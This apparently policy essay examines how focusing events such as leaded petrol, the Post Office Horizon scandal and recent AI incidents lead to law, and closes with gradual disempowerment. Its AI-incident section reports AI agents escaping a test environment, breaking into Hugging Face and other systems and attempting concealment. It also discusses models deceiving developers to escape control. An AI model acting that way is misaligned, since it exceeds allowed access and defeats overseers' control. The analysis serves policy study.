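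The most persuasive indicator came later still, from the national health survey. Kathryn Mahaffey, a government scientist, had asked for the survey to include lead, and it found that average blood lead fell between 1976 and 1980 almost in step with the amount of lead in petrol. Joel Schwartz, who followed Bridbord and Hanson at the EPA, used such data in the 1980s to defend the rule against deregulation and to argue for removing lead completely. The share of young children with blood lead of at least 10 micrograms per decilitre fell from nearly 80 per cent in the late 1970s to under 5 per cent in the early 1990s.

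The indicator therefore did more to protect and complete the reform than to start it. Health was not the only reason for the reform. Lead also ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet other pollution standards, so the EPA separately required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* dates the end of the main American phase-out to 1987.

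An indicator requires measurements, preferably taken by someone the industry does not pay, but a country can rely on evidence from elsewhere. Angrand and colleagues found no studies that tracked blood lead over several years in the general population of Pakistan, Indonesia, Russia or Australia, yet all four countries stopped using leaded petrol in cars. Algeria was the last country to stop, in 2021, 99 years after the additive went on sale.

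### Sub-postmasters go to court

The lawsuit over leaded petrol forced an agency to make a decision. Litigation can also establish facts that a powerful organisation denies, as it did in the British Post Office scandal.

Most British post offices are run by sub-postmasters, independent operators whose standard contract made them responsible for missing money. In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that sometimes reported losses that had not happened. *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill* (Evennett, 2024) dates the first reports of errors to 2000. The Post Office denied that the software was at fault and used its own investigators and lawyers to prosecute sub-postmasters for dishonesty. According to a government estimate, its cases and those of other prosecutors led to 983 convictions.

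Like the effects of lead, this harm was scattered and its cause was disputed. Each case looked like a local theft. In 2009, the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* reported on several sub-postmasters' problems with Horizon, and sub-postmasters formed a campaign group. The Post Office commissioned an outside review, whose interim report found faults in 2013. A mediation scheme followed, but the Post Office closed it in 2015.

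The campaigners then sued as a group of 555 claimants. In December 2019, 19 years after the first reported errors, the High Court ruled that the original Horizon system had contained bugs and errors and had not been robust enough. The judge also criticised how the Post Office had handled evidence and disclosed documents.

Claimants need money as well as standing, which is the legal right to bring a case. The Post Office had settled for £42.5 million plus costs a few days before the ruling, but £31 million of that went to the company that had financed the lawsuit. The remaining £11.5 million came to about £21,000 per claimant.

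The ruling did not clear anyone's criminal record, so people still had to appeal one by one, and by December 2023 only 93 had succeeded. *Post Office Convictions* (2023), a letter from the Horizon Compensation Advisory Board to the justice minister, explained that the number was so low because the Post Office had lost or destroyed much of the evidence and many victims distrusted the authorities too much to appeal. The board, which included two academics and two parliamentarians, recommended overturning all of the more than 900 convictions at once. It accepted that this would acquit a few guilty people.

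### A television drama and an Act of Parliament

The board sent its letter on December 14, 2023. In early January 2024 the commercial broadcaster ITV showed *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama about the sub-postmasters and their leader, Alan Bates. It ran over four nights and eventually reached 13.5 million viewers, according to BBC News' *Mr Bates vs Post Office drama lost £1m, ITV boss says*.

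Politicians reacted within days. Post Office Scandal's *Political leaders respond to Post Office drama as matter is debated* quotes Kevan Jones, an MP who sat on the advisory board, telling a fairly busy House of Commons that "we need more TV dramas" because this one had improved attendance so much. On January 10 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised a law to clear the victims. *Addressing the Post Office Horizon Scandal* (2024), a letter sent to all MPs that day, cites the board's recommendation. The Act became law on May 24, less than five months after the broadcast and 24 years after the first reported errors.

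Officials already knew most of what the drama revealed. A public inquiry had been running since 2020, and on December 19 the responsible minister, Kevin Hollinrake, had told Parliament that he was taking legal advice on what more he could do. The government might have acted eventually without the drama, but probably not so fast. In *Post Office Convictions & Compensation*, the Post Office's chief executive, Read (2024), credited the drama's publicity with spurring the search for a quicker solution.

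In Kingdon's terms, the drama opened a policy window for a proposal that was less than a month old. The earlier court ruling mattered too, because ministers no longer had to decide whether the sub-postmasters or the software were to blame. Experiments have found that a single victim's story has little effect on donations or support for regulation, but when millions of people watch a drama in the same week, politicians also see that voters are paying attention.

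The law overturning the convictions was unusually easy to pass. The main parties and the Post Office supported it, so no industry was lobbying against it. The main objection was constitutional, because Parliament had never overturned convictions like this. The chair of the Commons justice committee called the method "most undesirable", and Hollinrake defended it as the "least-worst option".

The law did not cover people whose convictions the Court of Appeal had already upheld, or cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) puts the department's prosecutions at about 100, and the department was still slowly reviewing them in July 2026. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes the compensation process as slow and adversarial. By October 2026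 the authorities had settled 87 per cent of claims, and total compensation had passed £1.7 billion (Lloyd, *Post Office scandal*, 2026).

The stated purposes of the UK Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* (2024) are to quash convictions and delete cautions. The Act put right an old harm but was not designed to stop another organisation from prosecuting people on the basis of faulty software.

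A drama like *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* requires media that are free to embarrass a state-owned company and can afford to do so. ITV lost about £1 million on the programme, although it was Britain's most-watched of the year so far when ITV disclosed the loss. Commercial broadcasters may therefore make fewer such dramas than would benefit the public. The story also needs characters whom viewers can follow. Alan Bates had lived through the scandal and led the campaign, whereas a child who has lost a few IQ points to lead exposure may never know it.

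### Harms that nothing stopped in time

AIDS spread in the United States for years while politicians avoided the subject. Many of the early victims were gay men, members of minorities or drug users. Boin and colleagues write that the Reagan administration began to treat the epidemic as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of AIDS in 1985. By then many people had died, and even rich countries took years more to bring the disease under control.

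Antibiotic resistance builds up as doctors overprescribe the drugs and patients use them as a cure-all. It appears as separate infections in different hospitals, and one patient's death would be hard to trace to a particular prescription. A lawsuit like the sub-postmasters' would therefore have no obvious defendant. Measuring resistance helps, but people still want cheap antibiotics when they are ill.

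Climate change has had all three substitutes for a focusing event. Scientists have measured it for decades, campaigners and state governments have pursued oil companies, and films and news reports have shown its victims. It also causes sudden disasters, such as forest fires, though each can have other causes too. Many countries have passed climate laws, but not soon enough to prevent substantial warming. Boin and colleagues observe that even declaring a "climate emergency" did not overcome politicians' hesitation. Cutting emissions has costs now, while much of the benefit will come after today's politicians have left office.

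## What AI incidents have changed in law so far

Generative AI, which produces text and images on request, has been in wide use for only four years, but several events involving it have already reached lawmakers. By comparison, leaded petrol was on sale for half a century before the United States limited it for health reasons. Four of the AI events can be examined in the same way as a shooting or a flood, by looking at what happened, how much attention it drew, what law followed, and whether anyone had proposed that law beforehand. These four are famous cases and only a small sample, so they can't show how often an incident leads to a law. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced list, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025.

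### ChatGPT and a law already in progress

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and by one widely quoted estimate the chatbot had 100 million users two months later. The launch caused no sudden harm, so it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, but it came while the European Union was writing a general law on AI.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated each system according to its purpose, with strict rules for software that ranks job applicants and almost none for spam filters, so it did not fit a chatbot that can do both jobs. National governments had been working on this gap for about a year when they agreed a negotiating position that covered general-purpose AI, six days after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the companies that build the underlying models. The final act, adopted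 in 2024, has a separate chapter on those models.

The EU would almost certainly have passed an AI law without ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's launch probably strengthened one part of it, much as the Elixir deaths strengthened one part of the 1938 drug law. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that the EU later amended parts of the act, as several governments were turning against regulation, but was still going ahead with it in June 2026.

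### Deaths of young chatbot users

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October, and the case made national news. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their son's death. Parents from both families testified before a Senate subcommittee the following month.

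Steve Padilla, a California state senator, had introduced a bill on companion chatbots in January 2025, between the first and second lawsuits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using many such chatbots. Legislators were already considering Padilla's bill when the second lawsuit was filed, and they might have passed it without the lawsuit.

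Newsom signed more child-protection laws in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

Legislators acted without scientific agreement about the cause. At the conference panel Bracy describes, Andrew Strait of the British government's AI Security Institute said that such links are hard to prove. He said that proving them for social media took whistleblowers and internal company studies, and that chatbot conversations are even harder to observe because they are private. Another speaker, Gill Whitehead, thought that society's "very low tolerance for harm to children" would lead to regulation if incidents continued.

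### The Grok images

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour at the peak, without the subjects' consent. Many appeared in public replies, so journalists could see the harm for themselves and the women could describe it.

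Most of the quick legal responses relied on laws or bills that had already been drafted. The British government brought into force an offence of creating such images, which Parliament had passed in 2025. The American Senate again passed a bill that would let victims sue, having first passed it in 2024. British and EU regulators opened investigations under existing online-safety laws.

### The breach of Hugging Face

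In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an internal test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. (An agent is a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision.) Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was limited.

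*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists later disclosures of break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, and of an OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian government portal for health statistics. The Australian prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the entry. Google confirmed its incidents about four months after they happened, and only when a newspaper asked. The public and policymakers learned of these events at roughly the same time, as Birkland's definition requires, but the companies often knew first.

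Members of Congress from both parties introduced a "kill switch" bill two days after OpenAI's statement. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In early September, two House members proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026). But by mid-September, the window for passing a law before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

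Participants in a Senate hearing on September 30 disagreed over remedies. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for whatever their systems damage. The law professor Paul Ohm suggested strict liability, which applies even without proof of fault, when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China would let AI agents operate without restraint when it restricts the internet so heavily.

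The White House chose to cooperate with AI companies. On September 29, President Trump, who had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier that month, signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies and called it "morally binding". He issued an executive order the same day, and the vice-president said the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

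A task force held its first official meeting on October 15, 2026, and has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. It is designing a system for companies to warn the government of breaches. But its members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

States used their existing powers. Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its records, and the attorneys general of Alabama and California later issued subpoenas (Dempsey, *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*). Florida sought an order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. An advocacy group sued under California's computer-access law. OpenAI called that suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

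### Which harms have led to statutes

| Event | Binding law | Other responses | Proposal beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT | Rules for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act | Debate in many countries | Yes, a bill from 2021 with a gap that governments were already filling |
| Deaths of young chatbot users | California's laws of 2025 and 2026 | Lawsuits, a Senate hearing | Partly: the first California bill came between the two lawsuits |
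| Grok images | A British offence brought into force | Investigations, a bill through the US Senate | Yes, in both countries |
| Hugging Face breach | No American federal statute so far | Bills, hearings, subpoenas, an executive order, a voluntary accord | Partly: state reporting laws existed but were too narrow |

Sexual abuse and harm to children have led to binding rules, while loss of control over AI agents has so far led mostly to inquiries and promises. An earlier alarm about what AI might do had a similar result. After Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find weaknesses in vital software on a large scale, Trump responded in June 2026 with an order that did not compel companies to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

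The victims are probably one reason. A grieving parent can testify, whereas the main victim in July was another technology company. The remedies also differ in how much they affect companies. A reminder every three hours costs a chatbot company little, but a power to shut down its best model could threaten the whole business. Legislators also had familiar laws on children and sexual images to copy.

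Politics also matters. California's legislature could act alone, while a federal law needed the support of a Republican Senate and a president who, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), remained opposed to regulation. This fits the evidence from gun laws that an event mostly helps a majority do what it already wants.

The comparison also comes too soon for the most recent event, because the breach happened less than five months ago. The Oil Pollution Act became law seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez spill, and Birkland looked for effects over a two-year period.

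### Public opinion

Public concern about AI may be a case of latent opinion. Ortutay reports that by the end of September 2026 many people worried that AI agents could break away and pursue their own aims. Lau and colleagues report that an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could threaten human existence, and that the resignation had gone viral. Binding safeguards had still stalled in Congress.

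Worry of this kind does not show how much people care, because someone can believe that AI threatens humanity and still vote on prices or immigration. The worry also followed months of alarming news, so it is hard to tell how much of it existed before the breach.

If Culpepper and Lee are right, AI is a promising subject for reform after a scandal as long as voters do not split by party, as they have on climate change. Politicians had not fully split by September. The "kill switch" bill had sponsors from both parties, and senators from both demanded information from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026). But if Republican voters come to see safety warnings as a hoax because their leaders call them one, opinion will be much harder to change after the next incident.

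### The debate over warning shots

People who work on AI safety use "warning shot" for an incident bad enough to alarm people but mild enough to leave them time to respond. The hope is that such an incident will open a policy window before a worse one happens. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that "these are our warning shots." Three state legislators from California, New York and Illinois used the same phrase after the breach, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), though they asked that day for an agreement among the companies.

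In a 2017 essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no incident would be a clear enough warning about advanced AI, because experts would go on disagreeing about what each development meant. He compared the problem to a room filling with smoke, where people stay seated because nobody else seems worried. A fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, and he expected no equivalent for advanced AI.

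The breach was open to two interpretations. Ortutay reports that critics of the industry blamed many of the incidents on companies' poor security, and Meta attributed its own incident to a "misconfiguration". Other people saw systems pursuing goals that nobody had given them. In Stone's terms, the first interpretation is a story of neglect, and its remedy is more secure testing. The second suggests that developers should slow down until they can control what they build. The two are compatible, but a legislator who wants to do little can accept the first and ignore the second.

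Both accounts remained plausible because key facts were missing. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) listed what outsiders still needed to know in July, such as how well OpenAI had secured the test, what incentives it had given the models, and how much the models differed from the versions on sale. They nevertheless think that future incidents can "catalyze moments of political consensus".

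Events may also work in combination. Simon MacDougall, who chaired the panel in Bracy's article, said that the biggest shock does not always lead to regulation, and that timing, public pressure, media reaction and how shocks combine all matter. The events of summer 2026 support his view as it applies to political attention. The breach alone led to a bill within two days, but people quoted in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* said that a bipartisan Senate bill under negotiation in September owed more to the Anthropic researcher's resignation.

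A warning shot can also fail to lead to reform. A signed accord and a task force could close the policy window by making people feel that they had dealt with the problem, without binding anyone. OpenAI also paused the training of its most advanced models in September and delayed a release, which may have reduced both the danger and the pressure for a law. A ready bill would not necessarily have passed, since the gun-show bills that were ready after Columbine failed. So far, incidents have put the control of AI on the agenda in Washington, but that attention has not yet overcome the opponents of regulation.

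### Why the breach fell outside the reporting laws

States had made some preparations. In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois later used the same definition of these incidents, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

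Arnold and Llerena doubted that the breach met all parts of the fourth category. Witnesses at the September hearing described attempts at concealment, which strengthens the case for deception, but the link to a future catastrophe is still hard to show. A California official told an August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local). OpenAI had disclosed the breach voluntarily, and has since asked the state to strengthen the law, which it once opposed (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

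The definition is circular, because governments want reports to judge how dangerous an incident was, yet a company has to report only if someone has already judged it dangerous. Arnold and Llerena would require brief reports of a much wider range of events, including those involving unreleased models, and keep the narrow definition for more burdensome disclosures. They would also let agencies revise the list by regulation, much as New York's Industrial Board could revise factory rules after 1913.

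The EU's rules are somewhat broader. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The act's definition of a serious incident also depends mainly on harm that has already happened. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, which other high-risk industries routinely use as evidence.

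### Testing the criteria on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. The criteria apply in order. Some events, such as a developer losing control of a model, trigger escalation at once, even without confirmed harm. Other incidents are escalated only if they cause severe harm that spreads across borders. A near miss can lead to a lower-level alert. In the test, five cases were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded.

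The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. The Grok images and the psychological harm from chatbots were harder cases because one image or conversation rarely counts as severe. Both escalated only because the framework, unlike SB 53, groups incidents that share a cause.

The grouping did not fully solve the problem. On the numerical severity scale, neither case reached level 4, the minimum for "severe", in any category of harm. Each scored 3 in several categories, but the scale included no method for combining scores. The escalations therefore seem to have relied partly on the researchers' judgement. Ten cases chosen by the people who wrote the criteria can show that gaps exist, but they can't be used to estimate how many incidents a law would miss.

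Counting incidents alone would not fill these gaps. Suppose reports of some AI failure rise from 100 to 200 in a year while use of the system triples. Reports per use then fall by a third. If the share of failures that people report also doubles, from a fifth to two-fifths, there are 500 failures in each year, and the true rate falls by two-thirds. Abraham and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much most AI systems are used or what share of their failures is reported. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because companies must report both collisions and miles driven.

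Demand for such figures already exceeds the supply. A blog post from the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud, which uses AI imitations of real people, as a standard business model. Four days later, the *Guardian* reported this as the finding of a study.

Gomez and colleagues call harms with no beginning or end "standing conditions". They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule triggered by incidents would apply permanently if this counted as one, and would never apply if it required a distinct event.

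One proposal would borrow a method from banks, which track fraud losses and act when the losses exceed an agreed limit. If the normal rate were 0.07 per cent, for instance, a regulator might investigate when the rate passed 0.09 per cent. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, since each now uses its own categories. The method also accepts the starting level as normal, which for lead would have meant tolerating the amount in nearly every American child's blood in the 1970s.

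## Whether gradual disempowerment would produce focusing events

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen if companies, governments and individuals just keep choosing whatever works better or costs less, even if no AI system rebels or seeks power. The AI harms that have led to binding laws so far had victims whom reporters could name, but gradual disempowerment would affect almost everyone and might not happen on any particular date.

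### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why institutions serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is deliberate control, such as voting, strikes and boycotts. They think it may matter more that institutions can't function without people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. This has been true of every known society, which makes its importance easy to miss.

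Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and for over a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour. A café serves the coffee people like because they have money to spend, and most have it because someone pays them to work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to others, but if AI can do nearly all mental work, there may be few other tasks to move to. Companies that keep people in charge would lose business to companies that don't, and people would stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. Wages could be a misleading guide, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, they rise while automation is partial and collapse before it is complete.

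Culture has depended on people to repeat its ideas and customs, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss ideas, which would let harmful ones spread with less human help. A small early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models readily adopted the same personality.

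The historian Charles Tilly argued that governments became more responsive because they needed citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded government to today's "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and can be less attentive to their citizens. Automated police and armies would remove another limit on governments, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue while ministers relied on AI systems to propose, draft and explain laws.

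Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a healthy institution would correct a failing one. First, businesses can buy political influence as easily as governments can restrain businesses, as the tobacco industry showed for decades. Second, the incentive to replace people exists in the economy, culture and government at the same time. Third, a remedy in one domain can weaken people's position in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, for example, people come to rely on a state that no longer needs their work.

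Gradual disempowerment could be "relative", in which people live comfortably but have little say, or "absolute", in which they struggle to obtain food or land. Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe, and they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. Their conclusion assumes that AI will become a better substitute for people in almost every role, and that voting and other deliberate controls are weak unless institutions also depend on people economically. Neither assumption can be tested yet.

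### A slow decline with a sudden end

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a related "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the usual fear of a "decisive" event, such as a takeover by a system far more intelligent than people.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and fabricated news has made public debate almost impossible. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, governments that no longer trust each other fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

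The blackout would easily meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event. But it would come too late, because the institutions that might respond would already have broken down. Only the smaller disruptions before 2040 could lead to protective law. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, there may be no final collapse, because the economy could keep growing while people lost control of it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations fell without ending humanity, and replies that today's societies are far more interconnected. This only partly answers the objection, because connections carry aid as well as shocks. She also accepts that the interactions are hard to track, so she proposes a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

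### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the two scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that slows the decline. In both, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, which he finds unlikely. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

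Jedlička calls the possible result a "social singularity", meaning that the expected arrival of very powerful AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, perhaps before such AI exists.

His objection is stronger against the idea that the decline would be smooth than against the idea that humans would end up disempowered. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a revolt can strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it. He also expects people who earn their living from AI to defend it. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but argue that competitors would eventually displace anyone who refused to use AI. The disagreement is therefore about whether resistance would be early and strong enough, which depends partly on whether people have an event to rally around.

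### Whether events would occur

The table shows, for the most event-like moment in each domain, whether it would be sudden, whether it would be concentrated on an identifiable group, and whether the public would see it as early as officials. These criteria come from Birkland's definition. The last column, on whether people could attribute the harm to AI, comes from Stone's work on causal stories. The ratings are inferences from the scenarios, not the results of a study.

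| Domain | Most event-like moment | Sudden | Concentrated | Visible | Attributable to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | One employer replaces thousands of staff at once | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed: weak sales or bad management could also explain it |
| Culture | A popular commentator turns out to be an AI system | Yes | Partly: the followers | Yes | Yes for the commentator, hardly for wider changes in culture |
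| State: decisions | The public learns that an AI system wrongly stopped thousands of people's benefits | The exposure is, but the errors may go back years | Yes | Often late | Yes, if officials disclose the system's role |
| State: force | Armed robots break up a protest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: many people would blame the police |
| Losses in one domain that reinforce losses in another | None obvious | No | No | No | No |

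Mass layoffs look like the most promising candidate for a focusing event, and employers have begun to link them to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts, recorded 75,321 in the United States in November 2026 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). According to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the same data, employers attributed 20,992 of these cuts, or 28 per cent, to AI. That was more than 16 times the October figure. Cuts attributed to AI totalled 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year, up 160 per cent on the same period of 2025. Andy Challenger, of the same firm, noted that the companies citing AI now include insurers and consumer goods makers as well as technology firms (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

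The wider labour market doesn't show a matching shock. Announced cuts from all causes were 41 per cent lower in those eleven months than a year before. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). The cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026 equal about one for every 1,200 people in the labour force. These are planned cuts, and the attribution to AI is the employers' own. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) said in October that labour data did not support that explanation. CFi.CN mentions several studies that have found no mass unemployment from AI so far, though workers early in their careers have been affected more.

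November's figures were weak in other ways. Employers cut 6,000 jobs overall, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Hourly pay rose 3.0 per cent over the year while inflation was near 4 per cent, so its buying power fell. But an economist quoted by Carbonaro attributes some of the slow hiring to an ageing workforce and lower immigration. These numbers could be used to support almost any view of AI.

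Employers can also cut jobs without a dramatic event. Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, and a company with several years can leave many posts empty as people retire or resign. A young person who never gets a first job because of such a plan can't know which job it would have been, and has no former colleagues to protest with. Layoffs are also common, whereas Birkland defines a focusing event as relatively rare.

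The use of force is more dramatic, but people may get used to it in stages. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions, similar to Birkland's and Kingdon's, for an AI incident to bring about an effective response. The incident must be sudden, shocking and unexpected, people must blame AI and turn against its development, and a policy must be ready. The analysis notes that drones dropping tear gas caused regional outrage in 2018 and 2024 but no lasting response. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces used only unmanned machines to capture a position, and the press still covers such attacks mainly as defence industry news. Armed robots facing a crowd in a rich democracy might shock people more. The analysis leaves the effect of job losses to future research.

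In culture, a bigger obstacle is that people may like what is happening to them and so rarely complain to legislators. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with the chatbot Claude that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions, and found that users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

Some losses of influence would produce no focusing event because nobody decides on them as a whole. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority that could hand over control. Humanity could instead lose control gradually through many local delegations, each of which may be reasonable. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that even in armed forces, where authority is clearly defined, small reductions in human control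 might go unnoticed until people had already given up that authority.

### How people would interpret them

An event can reach the political agenda without anyone connecting it to a loss of human influence. The British Post Office trusted its software over the people who used it, but the public saw the scandal as one of faulty software and a dishonest company. The Act that followed only cleared the victims.

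Jedlička argues that the true cause of layoffs matters less than whom the public holds responsible. People could blame AI, a greedy chief executive, foreign competition or the government. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already have an idea of what it would mean. A commenter on the post quotes the writer Gwern, who says a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact", because someone else may see the same incident as a minor bug that engineers can easily fix.

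A narrow interpretation of an event can still lead to a useful law. If an AI system wrongly stopped people's benefits, legislators might create a right to appeal to a human official. That would keep some officials in their posts and leave some decisions to humans, even if nobody had mentioned disempowerment.

Other remedies could make the deeper problem worse. After a wave of layoffs, the obvious response would be to pay the people who lost their jobs, perhaps from a tax on AI companies. This would prevent poverty, and recipients would keep some influence as consumers. But Kulveit and colleagues give it as an example of a remedy that leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them. A focusing event could therefore lead to a law that most people wanted but that reduces their influence.

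Events may also distract governments. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, argues that each visible crisis takes money and experts away from slow problems, until institutions can no longer work on those problems. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 nearly had this effect on the American rule against leaded petrol. In Sahoo's simulations, human institutions decline beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with the usual safeguards. These periods depend on values he assumed, so they illustrate his argument but are not forecasts.

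### Whether people would still have leverage

The victims in earlier cases often had little power themselves, but they benefited from the power of workers, shoppers or voters. Tammany Hall wanted the votes of New York's workers. Clothing brands worried about European shoppers after the Rana Plaza collapse, and British ministers knew that millions of voters had watched the drama about the sub-postmasters. Gradual disempowerment would weaken all three groups at the same time. A strike does little harm to a company with few human staff, and a company that sells mainly to other automated companies would lose little from a boycott.

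The threshold model used earlier for policy change can show why this matters. The numbers here are invented for illustration. As before, pressure for reform grows by 1 unit a year and the threshold starts at 10. But as people lose leverage, it takes more pressure to move the government, so the threshold now rises by r units a year. Reform comes in the first year t in which

t ≥ 10 + rt, or t ≥ 10 / (1 − r) if r is less than 1.

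To bring reform immediately, a focusing event in year t must add at least 10 + rt − t.

| Yearly rise in the threshold (r) | Reform without an event | Event needed in year 5 | Event needed in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 10 | 5 | None |
| 0.5 | Year 20 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 1 | Never | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | Never | 11 | 12 |

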